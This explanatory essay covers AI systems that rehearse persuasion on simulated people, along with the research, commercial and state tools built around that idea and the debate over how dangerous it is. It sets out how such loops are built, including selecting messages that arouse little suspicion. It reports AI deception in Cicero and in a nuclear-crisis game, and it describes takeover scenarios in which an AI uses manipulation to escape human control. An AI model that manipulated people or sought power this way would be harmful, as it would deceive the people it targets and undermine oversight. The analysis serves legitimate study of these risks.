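# AI systems that rehearse persuasion on simulated people, and the risk of manipulation

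## What it means to rehearse persuasion on simulated people

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. People who do it for a living often rehearse. Campaigns try slogans on focus groups, and lawyers practise opening statements on colleagues. An AI system can rehearse by building a model of the person it is trying to persuade, testing many messages on that model, and sending the real person whichever message did best. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, make this easy because the same program can both write the messages and simulate the audience. People disagree about whether such rehearsal would make AI dangerously persuasive or add little to what it can already do, partly because the word "simulation" covers several different techniques.

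### One appeal out of twenty

Suppose a charity wants a lapsed donor, Ruth, to give again. It knows she gave £30 after an earthquake, stopped a year later, and once wrote to complain about glossy mailings. Its AI system turns these facts into a short description of her and drafts twenty appeals. One tells a child's story, another gives the price of a vaccine, and another apologises for the mailings. The system shows each appeal to a language model told to answer as Ruth, and asks this simulated Ruth whether she would donate. The answers vary from run to run, so it asks several times and averages the results. It then sends the real Ruth the appeal with the highest average. When she writes back that she has lost her job, the system corrects its description of her and tests twenty possible replies in the same way.

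In the full loop, the AI system models the target, generates candidate messages, simulates the reactions, scores the candidates and selects one, sends it, and updates from the reply. Here the AI system is the persuader and Ruth is the target. Sending the top-scoring message out of n candidates is called best-of-n selection, and how much a larger n helps depends on how well the scores predict what real people do.

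Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, built something close to this for conversations about donating to Save the Children. Before each reply, their program had ChatGPT play both sides of several possible continuations. To score a continuation, it added a question asking whether the person would like to donate and had ChatGPT answer several times as that person. Five simulations took 18 seconds, but fifty took more than twelve minutes, far too long for a live chat.

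The drafting step needs to produce messages that differ in substance, since there is little use in choosing among twenty appeals that make the same point in different words. In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) had the model first write pieces of advice for the situation, at least one of them deliberately unorthodox, and then draft three messages for each combination of advice. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a fundraising system that performs the updating step after every exchange. It re-estimates the donor's personality as a list of 81 numbers and uses the new estimate to choose among 27 persuasive strategies.

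### How a language model plays a person

A language model can stand in for Ruth because it has learned to predict text that people wrote, including forum arguments, letters of complaint and interviews. To predict the next line of a sceptical pensioner's forum post well, it has to have learned something about how sceptical pensioners argue. If someone gives it a description of such a pensioner, followed by a charity's letter, the most likely continuation is roughly what that person would write back, so nobody has to program the pensioner's responses.

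Simulated people can behave unlike the real people they represent. In a sample conversation from Zeng and colleagues, the persuader asks the simulated donor how much to give. The donor replies as a fundraiser would, asking whether two dollars would feel comfortable and saying how many children the money would feed. Developers also train chatbots to be agreeable, which makes them poorly suited to playing someone reluctant. One remedy is to train the simulator to match real users' wording and decisions, as *TRACER* (2026) does for marketing conversations.

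### Scoring, judging and talking back

The simplest system that anyone calls a simulation is a reward model, which takes a message and returns a number for how good it is, in this case how far it will move someone's opinion. It doesn't generate the person's reaction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to predict the change in a person's belief at each turn. At every turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Applied to Ruth, such a model would return only two scores, four points for the vaccine appeal and three for the child's story.

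A judge model compares two messages and picks the better one. The audience simulator from Liu and colleagues works this way because language models tend to give near-identical scores to messages of similar quality but can still choose between them. Each simulated audience member compares every pair of candidate messages. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Twenty appeals require 190 comparisons per audience member. The judge takes on a point of view, so it can give the reasons Ruth might give, but it still reacts only to the opening message.

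A simulated target talks back over many turns. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) introduce an elaborate example, PersuArena, in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. Each target has a hidden profile that includes a reason for resisting: firm belief, a threat to identity, dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. The persuader sees only the conversation and has to infer the reason from it. Explicit rules govern the target's behaviour because, Liu and colleagues argue, simulated people are otherwise either far too compliant or arbitrarily stubborn. For example, if the persuader repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, the target becomes permanently resistant to it. A conversation can end in acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, or it can stall. Only a simulation with many turns can reveal that a promising opening invites a question the persuader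 can't answer well.

Careful researchers distinguish these techniques, but popular discussion mostly doesn't. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, lists reward models and simulated conversation partners as separate ways of measuring persuasion. A simulation that does more isn't necessarily more accurate. The reward model in the 2025 study only produces numbers, but it was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with actual people. A simulated target that chats fluently for ten turns may be based only on general text and its designers' reading of psychology. A result about one of these techniques is therefore weak evidence about the others.

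### Rehearsing in advance

Ruth's charity ran its simulations while it was writing, but a developer can also run them beforehand, through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the system produces an output and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The system retains what it learns over thousands of simulated conversations. It may then simulate nothing when it talks to a real person, so someone who checks for rehearsal only at that point would not find any.

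Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained a small persuader this way. After each exchange they had the simulated target rate its agreement with a claim from 0 to 4, and also its agreement with the opposite claim, since language models will sometimes agree with both. If *a* is the rating of the claim and *b* the rating of its opposite, the agreement score is

S = 0.5 + (a − b) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1. The reward for a successful argument is the gain in S divided by the gain that was still possible. Say the target starts at a = 1 and b = 3, so that S is 0.25, and an argument moves both ratings to 2, so that S is 0.5. The gain is 0.25 out of a possible 0.75, and the reward is one third. When S falls, the loss is divided by the starting score instead, and the reward is negative.

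PersuArena goes further by taking a measurement that no persuader could get from a human being. After each reply, the program copies the conversation and asks the copy three yes-or-no questions, including whether it is more open to the proposal than before. It records how strongly the model leans towards yes, then discards the copy, so the questions don't affect the original conversation. Rewarding changes in these measurements, along with the outcome, produced a persuader that won full acceptance in 52.5% of test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model that Liu and colleagues tried. The same language model that supplied the measurements during training played every target in that test.

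The two kinds of rehearsal can also be combined. In *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), the system drafts several replies at each turn, continues the conversation from each one for a few steps with a simulated user, and has an evaluator score the resulting conversations. The resulting preferences become training data.

### When the simulated person is an opponent

Ruth has no strategy against the charity, but a car dealer has one against a buyer, and so does a rival campaign or a foreign government. Such opponents have their own aims, hold back information, and change tactics in response to the persuader. The persuader then needs the strategy that does best against those the opponent is likely to use.

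Game theorists have had a procedure for this, called fictitious play, since the 1950s. A player records how the opponent acted in past rounds, uses the record to predict the next move, chooses the best reply to that prediction, and updates the record after each round. The record is hard to use in conversation because people rarely say exactly the same thing twice. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a language model the past rounds and having it play the opponent. AI systems played both sides in their games. In a haggling game, the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, both figures are private, and the two sides bargain over the difference of 20. The system drafts five replies, plays each through to the end of the negotiation against the simulated opponent, and sends the one with the best payoff.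 The researchers also played seven bargaining styles against one another, including cunning, desperate, fair-minded and tit-for-tat. None was best against all the others, which is the argument for modelling the particular opponent.

*CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) put AI models on both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and they did attempt deception.

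### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Scholars define persuasion more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational persuasion, follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining it as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person remains free to choose. The last condition excludes threats. Requiring intention is awkward for AI, and *Artificial Influence* (2023) drops the requirement because a system may change its users' beliefs without its designers meaning it to. Defining persuasion broadly, as any change in belief or action caused by communication, avoids having to decide what an AI system intends.

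Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, or by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Deception means leading someone to believe something false, whether by lying or by choosing truths that mislead. A persuader can also manipulate someone without saying anything false. The charity persuades Ruth if it tells her accurately what a vaccine costs. It deceives her, and so manipulates her, if it tells her that a matching offer ends tonight when no such offer exists. It also manipulates her if it has worked out that she gives when she is lonely and times a truthful letter for the anniversary of her husband's death.

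Nothing in the loop separates these cases. The score measures how likely Ruth is to give, and the highest-scoring letter goes out. In the experiment behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a few lines of instructions gave the AI persuader permission to lie to the human participants. The rest of the set-up would have worked equally well for an honest persuader. Any restraint has to come from the model that drafts the messages, which may refuse to write lies, or from a penalty that someone builds into the score.

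Rehearsing persuasion on simulated people does not necessarily make a system more manipulative. People who talked to the donation chatbot from Yu and colleagues rated it more convincing and less manipulative than plain ChatGPT, with manipulation scores of 2.29 and 2.96 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence, because each system had only about forty raters, and ratings may miss subtle manipulation since people mostly notice it when it is clumsy.

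### How an experiment measures a persuasive effect

Researchers test whether a message persuades real people by running a randomised experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Each then talked to a randomly assigned partner: an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final agreement among participants who talked to a persuader minus the average in the control group. If those averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

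The control group is needed because people's answers drift when they rate the same statement twice, and a simple before-and-after comparison would include that drift in the persuader's measured effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else. An effect of 8 points is an average that could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed their minds. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions achieved 8.3 points in that study.

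Some experiments measure what people do with money, because a slider records only their opinions. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) let participants give away part of a ten-cent bonus after reading charity appeals. In a separate study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations to Save the Children.

Studies on simulated targets often report points too, but they measure something different. On one set of topics, a persuader trained by Han and colleagues shifted the agreement of the model it had practised on by 23 points, a second model's by 11 and a third's by 21. These figures are before-and-after changes in a language model's own ratings, with no control group for comparison, and they vary about twofold depending on which model plays the target.

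## The case that simulation would make AI dangerously persuasive

Much of the worry about AI persuasion doesn't depend on the experiments with simulated targets. Philosophers and AI researchers were writing about machines that could talk people into things years before any chatbot could hold a good conversation. Rehearsal matters to their argument because it is a possible way for an AI system to become more persuasive than the people whose writing it learned from.

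### Where the worry comes from

The best-known version of this worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an AI system might use to take control of the world, including social manipulation, hacking and strategic planning. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, lists the uses he has in mind for social manipulation as escaping human control, winning support, and steering people's actions towards the system's goals. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system wouldn't have to start with that level of social skill, since one that was good at AI research could improve its own.

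Later in the book, Bostrom describes something close to rehearsal, in which an AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated human minds, expose them to different stimuli and study their reactions to better understand human psychology. He raises this because the simulated minds might suffer, but the same procedure would also help a system learn how to persuade people.

In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence would bring power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control them.

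In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, considers persuasive systems much less capable than a superintelligence. Suppose a person knows that they are about to talk to an AI system that may lie to them and show them fake videos, and they can talk to it for as long as they like. Barnes calls the system highly competent at persuasion if there is an even chance that the person comes away trusting it above every other source of information for the next few days. She also describes two milder systems. One is a companion that, after some months, affects a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant that people find so reliable on everyday matters that they let it filter their news.

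Barnes estimated the chance that about $100 million of dedicated work could produce each system at least a year before AI can make long-range strategic plans. She gave 15% for the highly persuasive system and 30% for each milder one, but called the numbers "very made-up". She judged the whole danger to be perhaps a tenth as large as that of the standard scenarios in which developers fail to align AI with human aims. She thought persuasion might come early because it gives quick feedback, while a plan that unfolds over years gives far fewer chances to learn. A conversation lasts minutes, the other person's attitude shows straight away, and skilled human persuaders provide examples to imitate.

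In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" but gave no argument, so the post is little more than evidence of what a well-placed person expected. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive AI would win over many people in one go, possibly including himself.

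*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI system seeking power wouldn't need to win over a whole population. It could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort behind those who made progress. Lenin and Bonaparte took control of states with human powers of persuasion, so the post argues that a slightly more persuasive and more patient AI should be able to do the same. The heads of AI companies would be especially valuable targets, because their models talk to so many people and write so much of the world's software. The post also points to people who have wrecked their lives after becoming delusional in long exchanges with chatbots.

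Those cases show that some people are very open to influence from a chatbot. But nothing suggests that the chatbots were carrying out a plan, and the author accepts that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average. The historical examples are also a biased sample, because most people who set out to become dictators fail. The post answers that an AI system could back many candidates, but that would work only if nobody noticed.

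### The argument in five premises

A commenter on that post made the connection with simulation: being able to simulate someone accurately turns persuasion into "an optimisation problem". Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI system can simulate a person or an audience well enough to predict how they will react to a message.
2. By searching through many candidate messages, it can find ones that no human persuader would have thought of.
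3. Rehearsal is cheap and private, and a failed attempt costs nothing because the real person never sees it.
4. A message that works on the simulated person also works on the real one.
5. The extra influence is strong enough, or reaches enough people, to matter.

If all five premises are true, a system that rehearses could influence people in ways that no human has managed and nobody has learned to resist. None of the writers above defends all five. Barnes, for instance, mostly expects developers to train persuaders on feedback from real people, which would make the premises about simulation unnecessary.

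Rehearsing persuasion on simulated people is cheap and private. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people talk to the system and then report their opinions. That is about $3.33 a conversation, and any participant could tell a journalist about the project. A simulated conversation can cost far less and involves no human participant who could reveal the project.

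People adapt to the persuasive tricks they see, especially the ones that fail. A system that discards its failures in private simulation gives them fewer chances to learn. This privacy also weakens a common reassurance, which *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relays from a friend of the author, that societies differ from computers because they notice new tricks and adapt to them. If the system's score also penalises messages that make the simulated target suspicious, the messages that survive will tend to be the ones a real target is least likely to question. This is the most direct way for rehearsal to produce manipulation rather than better honest argument.

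A simulation of Ruth could help an AI persuade her without reproducing her thoughts or exact words, as long as the appeal it rates highest would work well on her. The commenter also suggested sorting people into groups and finding out which arguments work on each group, instead of simulating individuals. A second commenter objected that persuasion involves much more than choosing arguments. Charles Manson, for example, controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and words that work when a frightening man says them may do nothing when an AI says them. But this commenter admitted to having no real argument against trying things out on a simulated person and keeping what works.

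The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that what persuades simulated people will also persuade real ones, which even some people who expect very persuasive AI doubt. In the LessWrong discussion *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, one participant predicts that a system trained on a large population of real users, for example in marketing, would become a super-persuader. But the participant thinks simulated users would be of limited help, because a system can exploit them in ways that "don't generalise to humans".

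The writers disagree about how dramatic the influence would have to be to matter. Barnes worries most about the effect on ideologies. At present people pass on their beliefs imperfectly, and plainly false beliefs tend to lose ground. Very persuasive AI would remove some of these limits and favour whichever ideologies are spread most aggressively. People who feared manipulation by the other side's AI might then cut themselves and their children off from everything except their own side's material. The result could be groups that can no longer cooperate, or a permanent dictatorship.

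A commenter on Barnes's essay thought this was more exotic than it needed to be. In the commenter's scenario, writers and recommendation systems use AI to make political content twice as effective as it was in 2020, and the cost of censorship falls a hundredfold, all without anyone building a charismatic chatbot. The figures are invented, but the scenario illustrates how a modest improvement could be dangerous if governments and movements apply it to everyone all the time. It also fits better with what researchers have measured so far, since AI systems already out-persuade champion debaters in trials but don't change most people's views very much.

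### The comparison with board games

The best precedent for becoming superhuman through rehearsal comes from board games. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That older version had surprised observers with a move that it estimated a human would play about once in ten thousand times. Practice on simulated people could perhaps lead a machine to equally unfamiliar ways of persuading real people.

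AlphaGo Zero, however, practised on a simulated board that followed the exact rules of Go. A win in practice was a win under the same rules that applied against Lee, so more practice made the program better at Go. A language model's portrayal of Ruth is a guess, and so is its score for each appeal. More practice against a simulated Ruth makes a persuader better at getting high scores from the simulator, which helps it persuade the real Ruth only as far as the simulator resembles her.

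A simple calculation shows how much the resemblance matters. Suppose that the real effects of the candidate messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points. Suppose also that the simulated scores follow a bell curve and correlate with the real effects at *r*, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On average, the message with the highest simulated score then beats a randomly chosen candidate by

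gain = r × s × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.87 for 20 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. If *s* is 1 point and *r* is 0.5, choosing the best of 20 messages gains about 0.9 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 gains about 1.6. A perfect simulator would gain nearly 1.9 points from just 20 messages. Fifty times as much search is therefore worth less than doubling the simulator's accuracy.

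People who worry about rehearsal can reply that none of these numbers is fixed. A more inventive system would write more varied messages, which raises *s*, and better data about people would raise *r*. A long conversation offers a new choice at every turn, so small advantages could add up, especially for a companion that talks to someone every day. But unlike the Go program, which needed nothing from the outside world to improve, a persuader needs evidence about real people to know whether its simulator is getting better or worse.

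### Cicero

The board game Diplomacy is closer to real persuasion than Go is because its players negotiate, though its moves still follow exact rules. Seven players, each in charge of a European power, talk privately in pairs and then all move at once. Their promises aren't binding. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's Cicero, the first program to play the full game with people at a high level. Cicero did this by predicting what the other players would do.

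Before writing to another player, Cicero used the board and the conversations so far to predict everyone's likely moves. It then looked for a good move of its own, adjusting the predictions to account for how the players would respond to one another. Its plan combined this move with one it would try to get the other player to make. A language model, trained on about 40,000 games that people had played online, wrote messages to fit the plan.

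In a step close to rehearsal, Cicero could then recalculate the players' likely moves as if it had already sent a message, and discard the message if it made Cicero's planned move less valuable. This stopped it from, for example, telling a neighbour that it planned to attack them. Expert players compared messages in 127 situations, and in 62% of comparisons they preferred the message this filter had accepted. Random choice would have given 50%, so the filter helped modestly.

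Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. It probably would not have done so well through self-play alone. A program that practises only with copies of itself can settle into conventions that humans don't share, such as what counts as a fair offer, and then play badly with people. To prevent this, Meta's researchers penalised predictions and plans that strayed too far from how people play. They needed a great deal of human data to keep the simulated players realistic, even in a game with fixed rules and a limited set of moves.

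Later research has made Cicero a weaker example of persuasion than its results suggest. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually outplayed its opponents through strategy, but was poor at persuading or deceiving them. Its developers had intended it to be largely honest and had it write messages that matched its plans. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found cases where it broke its promises, including one where it agreed to an attack with Germany while assuring England of its protection.

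Cicero is therefore evidence that predicting people's decisions helps a machine achieve its goals, but much weaker evidence that searching through possible messages finds unusually persuasive ones. Newer systems, such as the haggling program that has a language model play its opponent, simulate what the other side says as well as what it does, but their published tests have mostly been against other AI systems.

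### What governments and companies have built

Intelligence agencies have long tried to predict what foreign leaders will do, and the CIA's chatbots, which simulate those leaders, extend that work. The Star reports that the agency developed them over about two years to help analysts who profile leaders. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the tool as cheap and quick to deploy. Officials gave no figures for how often the virtual leaders respond as the real ones would. They also didn't mention testing messages on them, so the public evidence shows that the CIA simulates leaders but not that it rehearses persuasion on the simulations.

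DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has come closer to describing the whole loop, though as a goal. In 2018 it announced COMPASS, a programme to work out an adversary's intentions in conflicts short of open war, partly by choosing actions that would provoke informative responses. A later notice, for a programme called Theory of Mind, proposed tools to help officials find the best strategies for deterring adversaries or encouraging particular actions. These notices describe research DARPA would like to fund, and aren't evidence that anyone has built such a system.

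Companies already sell this kind of rehearsal. The London start-up Artificial Societies sells simulated audiences so that customers can test posts and marketing messages before publishing them. Aaru, a New York company, builds simulated populations and asks them what they would buy or how they would vote. In 2025 the consultancy EY reported that Aaru had reproduced EY's survey of wealthy investors in a day, with a median correlation of 90% between simulated and real answers.

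That figure makes simulation look more useful for message testing than it is. Levels of agreement often vary widely between survey questions, so a model can get a high correlation by knowing that nearly everyone agrees with one statement and hardly anyone with another. A campaign choosing between two decent appeals needs to predict a difference of perhaps a point or two. A simulator could predict the survey answers very well and still do no better than chance at picking the stronger appeal.

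GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, has attracted the most alarm. In 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, came across 399 pages of its internal documents, which an unhappy employee seems to have leaked. They released the pages in *The GoLaxy Documents* as evidence of AI-driven propaganda "at scale". In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein described fake online identities that could "in theory" be tailored to a single target, and Benson was struck by how well they could adapt. By October 2026 they were warning, in The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation*, that China was about to run the largest influence operation in history.

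The documents give good evidence that GoLaxy collects huge amounts of data. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), they describe profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and the collection of about four million posts a day from X. Former US officials said American agencies had information confirming that the firm worked for Chinese intelligence. The documents also describe actual campaigns, one of which used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policy. That campaign seems to have made little difference, since public opposition eventually forced the government to drop the policy. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing election work, and it removed references to its government security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

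GoLaxy's claims about its technology come from its own sales material. In a presentation for senior officials, the company wrote that the Ministry of State Security and military units were already using parts of its "GoPro" propaganda system. It also said it had monitored 9.66 million Twitter users and picked out more than 3,000 key participants in two political disputes, along with over 100 opinion leaders. Ordinary software can find the people who post most about a dispute. The company's claims to respond in real time and to have "produced certain political effects" are much harder to check, and The New York Times could not establish from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and send targeted propaganda automatically.

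The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, found a plan to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences. The project was to produce at least 100 virtual personas able to converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. These personas were meant to talk to real people, whereas rehearsing persuasion requires simulated listeners. The same models could also simulate listeners, but none of these accounts describes GoLaxy testing messages on a simulated audience before sending them.

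A second leak, from the Chinese censorship firm Geedge Networks, involves prediction more directly. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, report that the firm's researchers explored using language models to combine data on people's location, browsing and social contacts, and so predict what individuals the state considered harmful would do next. The firm then seems to have turned to simpler methods because it was short of advanced chips. Benson and Goldstein accept that the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hoped. The purpose was to stop dissent before it spread, and there is no sign that the firm tried to change anyone's mind.

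In *Outsourcing Influence*, Mareike Ohlberg (2026) studied GoLaxy and its competitors and found a large industry in which fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing and human operators did much of the work. She also found that GoLaxy was short of money. She expects generative AI to ease some of these limits, especially the shortage of staff who write foreign languages well. But the obstacle singled out in GoLaxy's own documents was the difficulty of keeping convincing fake accounts running on Western platforms without detection, which has little to do with finding the right words.

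## The case that simulation would add little

Sceptics have different reasons for doubting that rehearsal on simulated people is dangerous. Some think that people are hard to manipulate however well a persuader chooses its words. Others think that a persuader's main problem is reaching an audience, as GoLaxy found when it struggled to keep its fake accounts running. A third group expects simulated people to be a poor guide to real ones. A persuader could face all three obstacles at once, but there is a serious reply to each.

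### Why people should be hard to manipulate

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, has done most to develop the first doubt. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) argues against a tradition, running from ancient Greece to Marxism, that portrays people as far too ready to accept harmful messages. He explained the evolutionary reasoning in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, crediting it to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Senders who gain nothing evolve to stop sending, and receivers who keep being harmed evolve to stop listening, much as cave animals lose the eyesight they no longer need. Human ancestors who checked what strangers told them would therefore have done better than those who believed all of it.

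Both outcomes occur in nature. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which a sick or old gazelle can't do, so the dogs can rely on the jump as a sign of fitness. A foetus has no equally reliable way to signal how much nourishment it needs. It and its mother produce huge amounts of hormones with opposing effects, and she gives it about as much as she would have anyway.

Mercier thinks humans started out suspicious and became more open to what others told them. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, probably because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans came to accept far more information than other apes do, which was safe because they also got better at checking it. He calls this "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, assess the argument for it, and consider whether the speaker knows the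 truth and has a reason to tell it. For example, you may trust your brother completely but still not believe him when he tells you to fold at poker, because he wants to win the hand.

If Mercier is right, a search through thousands of messages is unlikely to turn up a phrase that gets past these checks. People tend to ignore a message that contradicts their views and has neither a trusted source nor a good argument. But good arguments do change minds. In laboratory studies, people who feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle give it up quite easily once someone explains the right one. An AI system searching for the most persuasive message might therefore often end up choosing the one that gives the best reasons.

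In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. He also reinterprets Stanley Milgram's experiments, often cited as evidence of blind obedience, in which a scientist told participants to give someone what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. The usual account is that about 60% continued to the strongest shock. Among those who had no doubt that the shocks were real, only about a quarter did, which is still a lot of people, and the scientist had to argue with them before they would continue.

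One objection is that evolution could prepare people only for the kinds of influence their ancestors met. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, drew a comparison with our tastes in food, which once led us to a healthy diet but offer little protection against snacks designed by thousands of food scientists. Mercier answered that most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. This is less reassuring than he intended, because a small error repeated every day is enough to make many people ill.

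Chatbots may be a clear case of an influence that people's usual defences are poorly suited to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model argued against every participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so arguing with it seemed pointless. People might defend their politics or savings more vigorously than their exercise routine, but the result suggests that they can fail to argue back against an AI when they would against a person.

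Scams are another problem for Mercier's view. A fraudster can make a living from a message that nearly everyone deletes, so the average person's caution doesn't help much. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but disputes Mercier's conclusion that deception is rare and usually fails. Mercier admits he has never found a great explanation for homoeopathy's popularity in France.

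There may also be persuasion methods that nobody has been able to use yet. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* compares some strategies to a complex engine, which works well only after a lot of refinement. No human persuader has had the data or time to find the version of such a strategy that works on a particular kind of person, but an AI system with records of millions of conversations might. People could hardly have evolved resistance to a method that no one had tried on them. But this is a guess about what such a system would find.

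A persuader could also pass every check honestly. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Johnson gave senators the assignments they wanted and gained influence in return, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI system that understood what millions of people wanted could find far more of these deals. Each person might be right to accept, yet together they could give the system more power than any of them wanted it to have, and vigilance against lies would not prevent this.

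The evolutionary argument is a good reason to doubt that any sentence could work like a hypnotist's trigger. It applies much less to an AI system that is simply better than humans at finding reasons and offers that appeal to people.

### Getting people to listen

Most messages fail because hardly anyone reads them. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that a propagandist can commission an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, but that getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook costs a lot. Perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will read to the end. When Wiblin suggested that AI would let propagandists test more versions, Mercier replied that propagandists would get no feedback unless people read those versions. A simulated audience can provide that feedback, but the propagandist still has to get real people to read the winning version.

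Readers also have to trust the source. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, a set of interview highlights, Mercier says people judge broadly plausible news mainly by its source. He expects them to keep relying on newspapers and colleagues they trust, however much junk AI adds to the internet.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. He puts most emphasis on the difficulty of getting someone's attention, and says that shifting a view the person already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign using language models would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which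 is a useful saving but not enough to transform politics.

The same arithmetic also gives persuaders a reason to rehearse. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that the message persuades them. If it costs $1 to reach a voter and the message persuades one in 60, each persuaded voter costs $60. A message that persuades one in 40 reduces this to $40. A better message is therefore worth more when attention is expensive, provided the campaign can get an audience at all.

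Tadepalli is more sceptical than Simon about what the experiments show. Tadepalli found no sign of effective AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections or in foreign influence operations, and concludes that laboratory results don't carry over to the real world. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered for a long conversation, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source from the start, whereas a canvasser has to get the attention of someone who is closing the door. The conclusion covers only direct communication, not cases such as an AI system that controls what a social media platform recommends.

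Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, rates AI's overall persuasive ability on four levels: the median person, the median professional doing their job, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person), and superhuman. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher position, but Linch gives more weight to a general impression that AI persuasion has had little effect on the world. The rating is informal, and Linch is moderately uncertain about it, partly because practical and ethical limits may stop experimenters from seeing everything the models can do.

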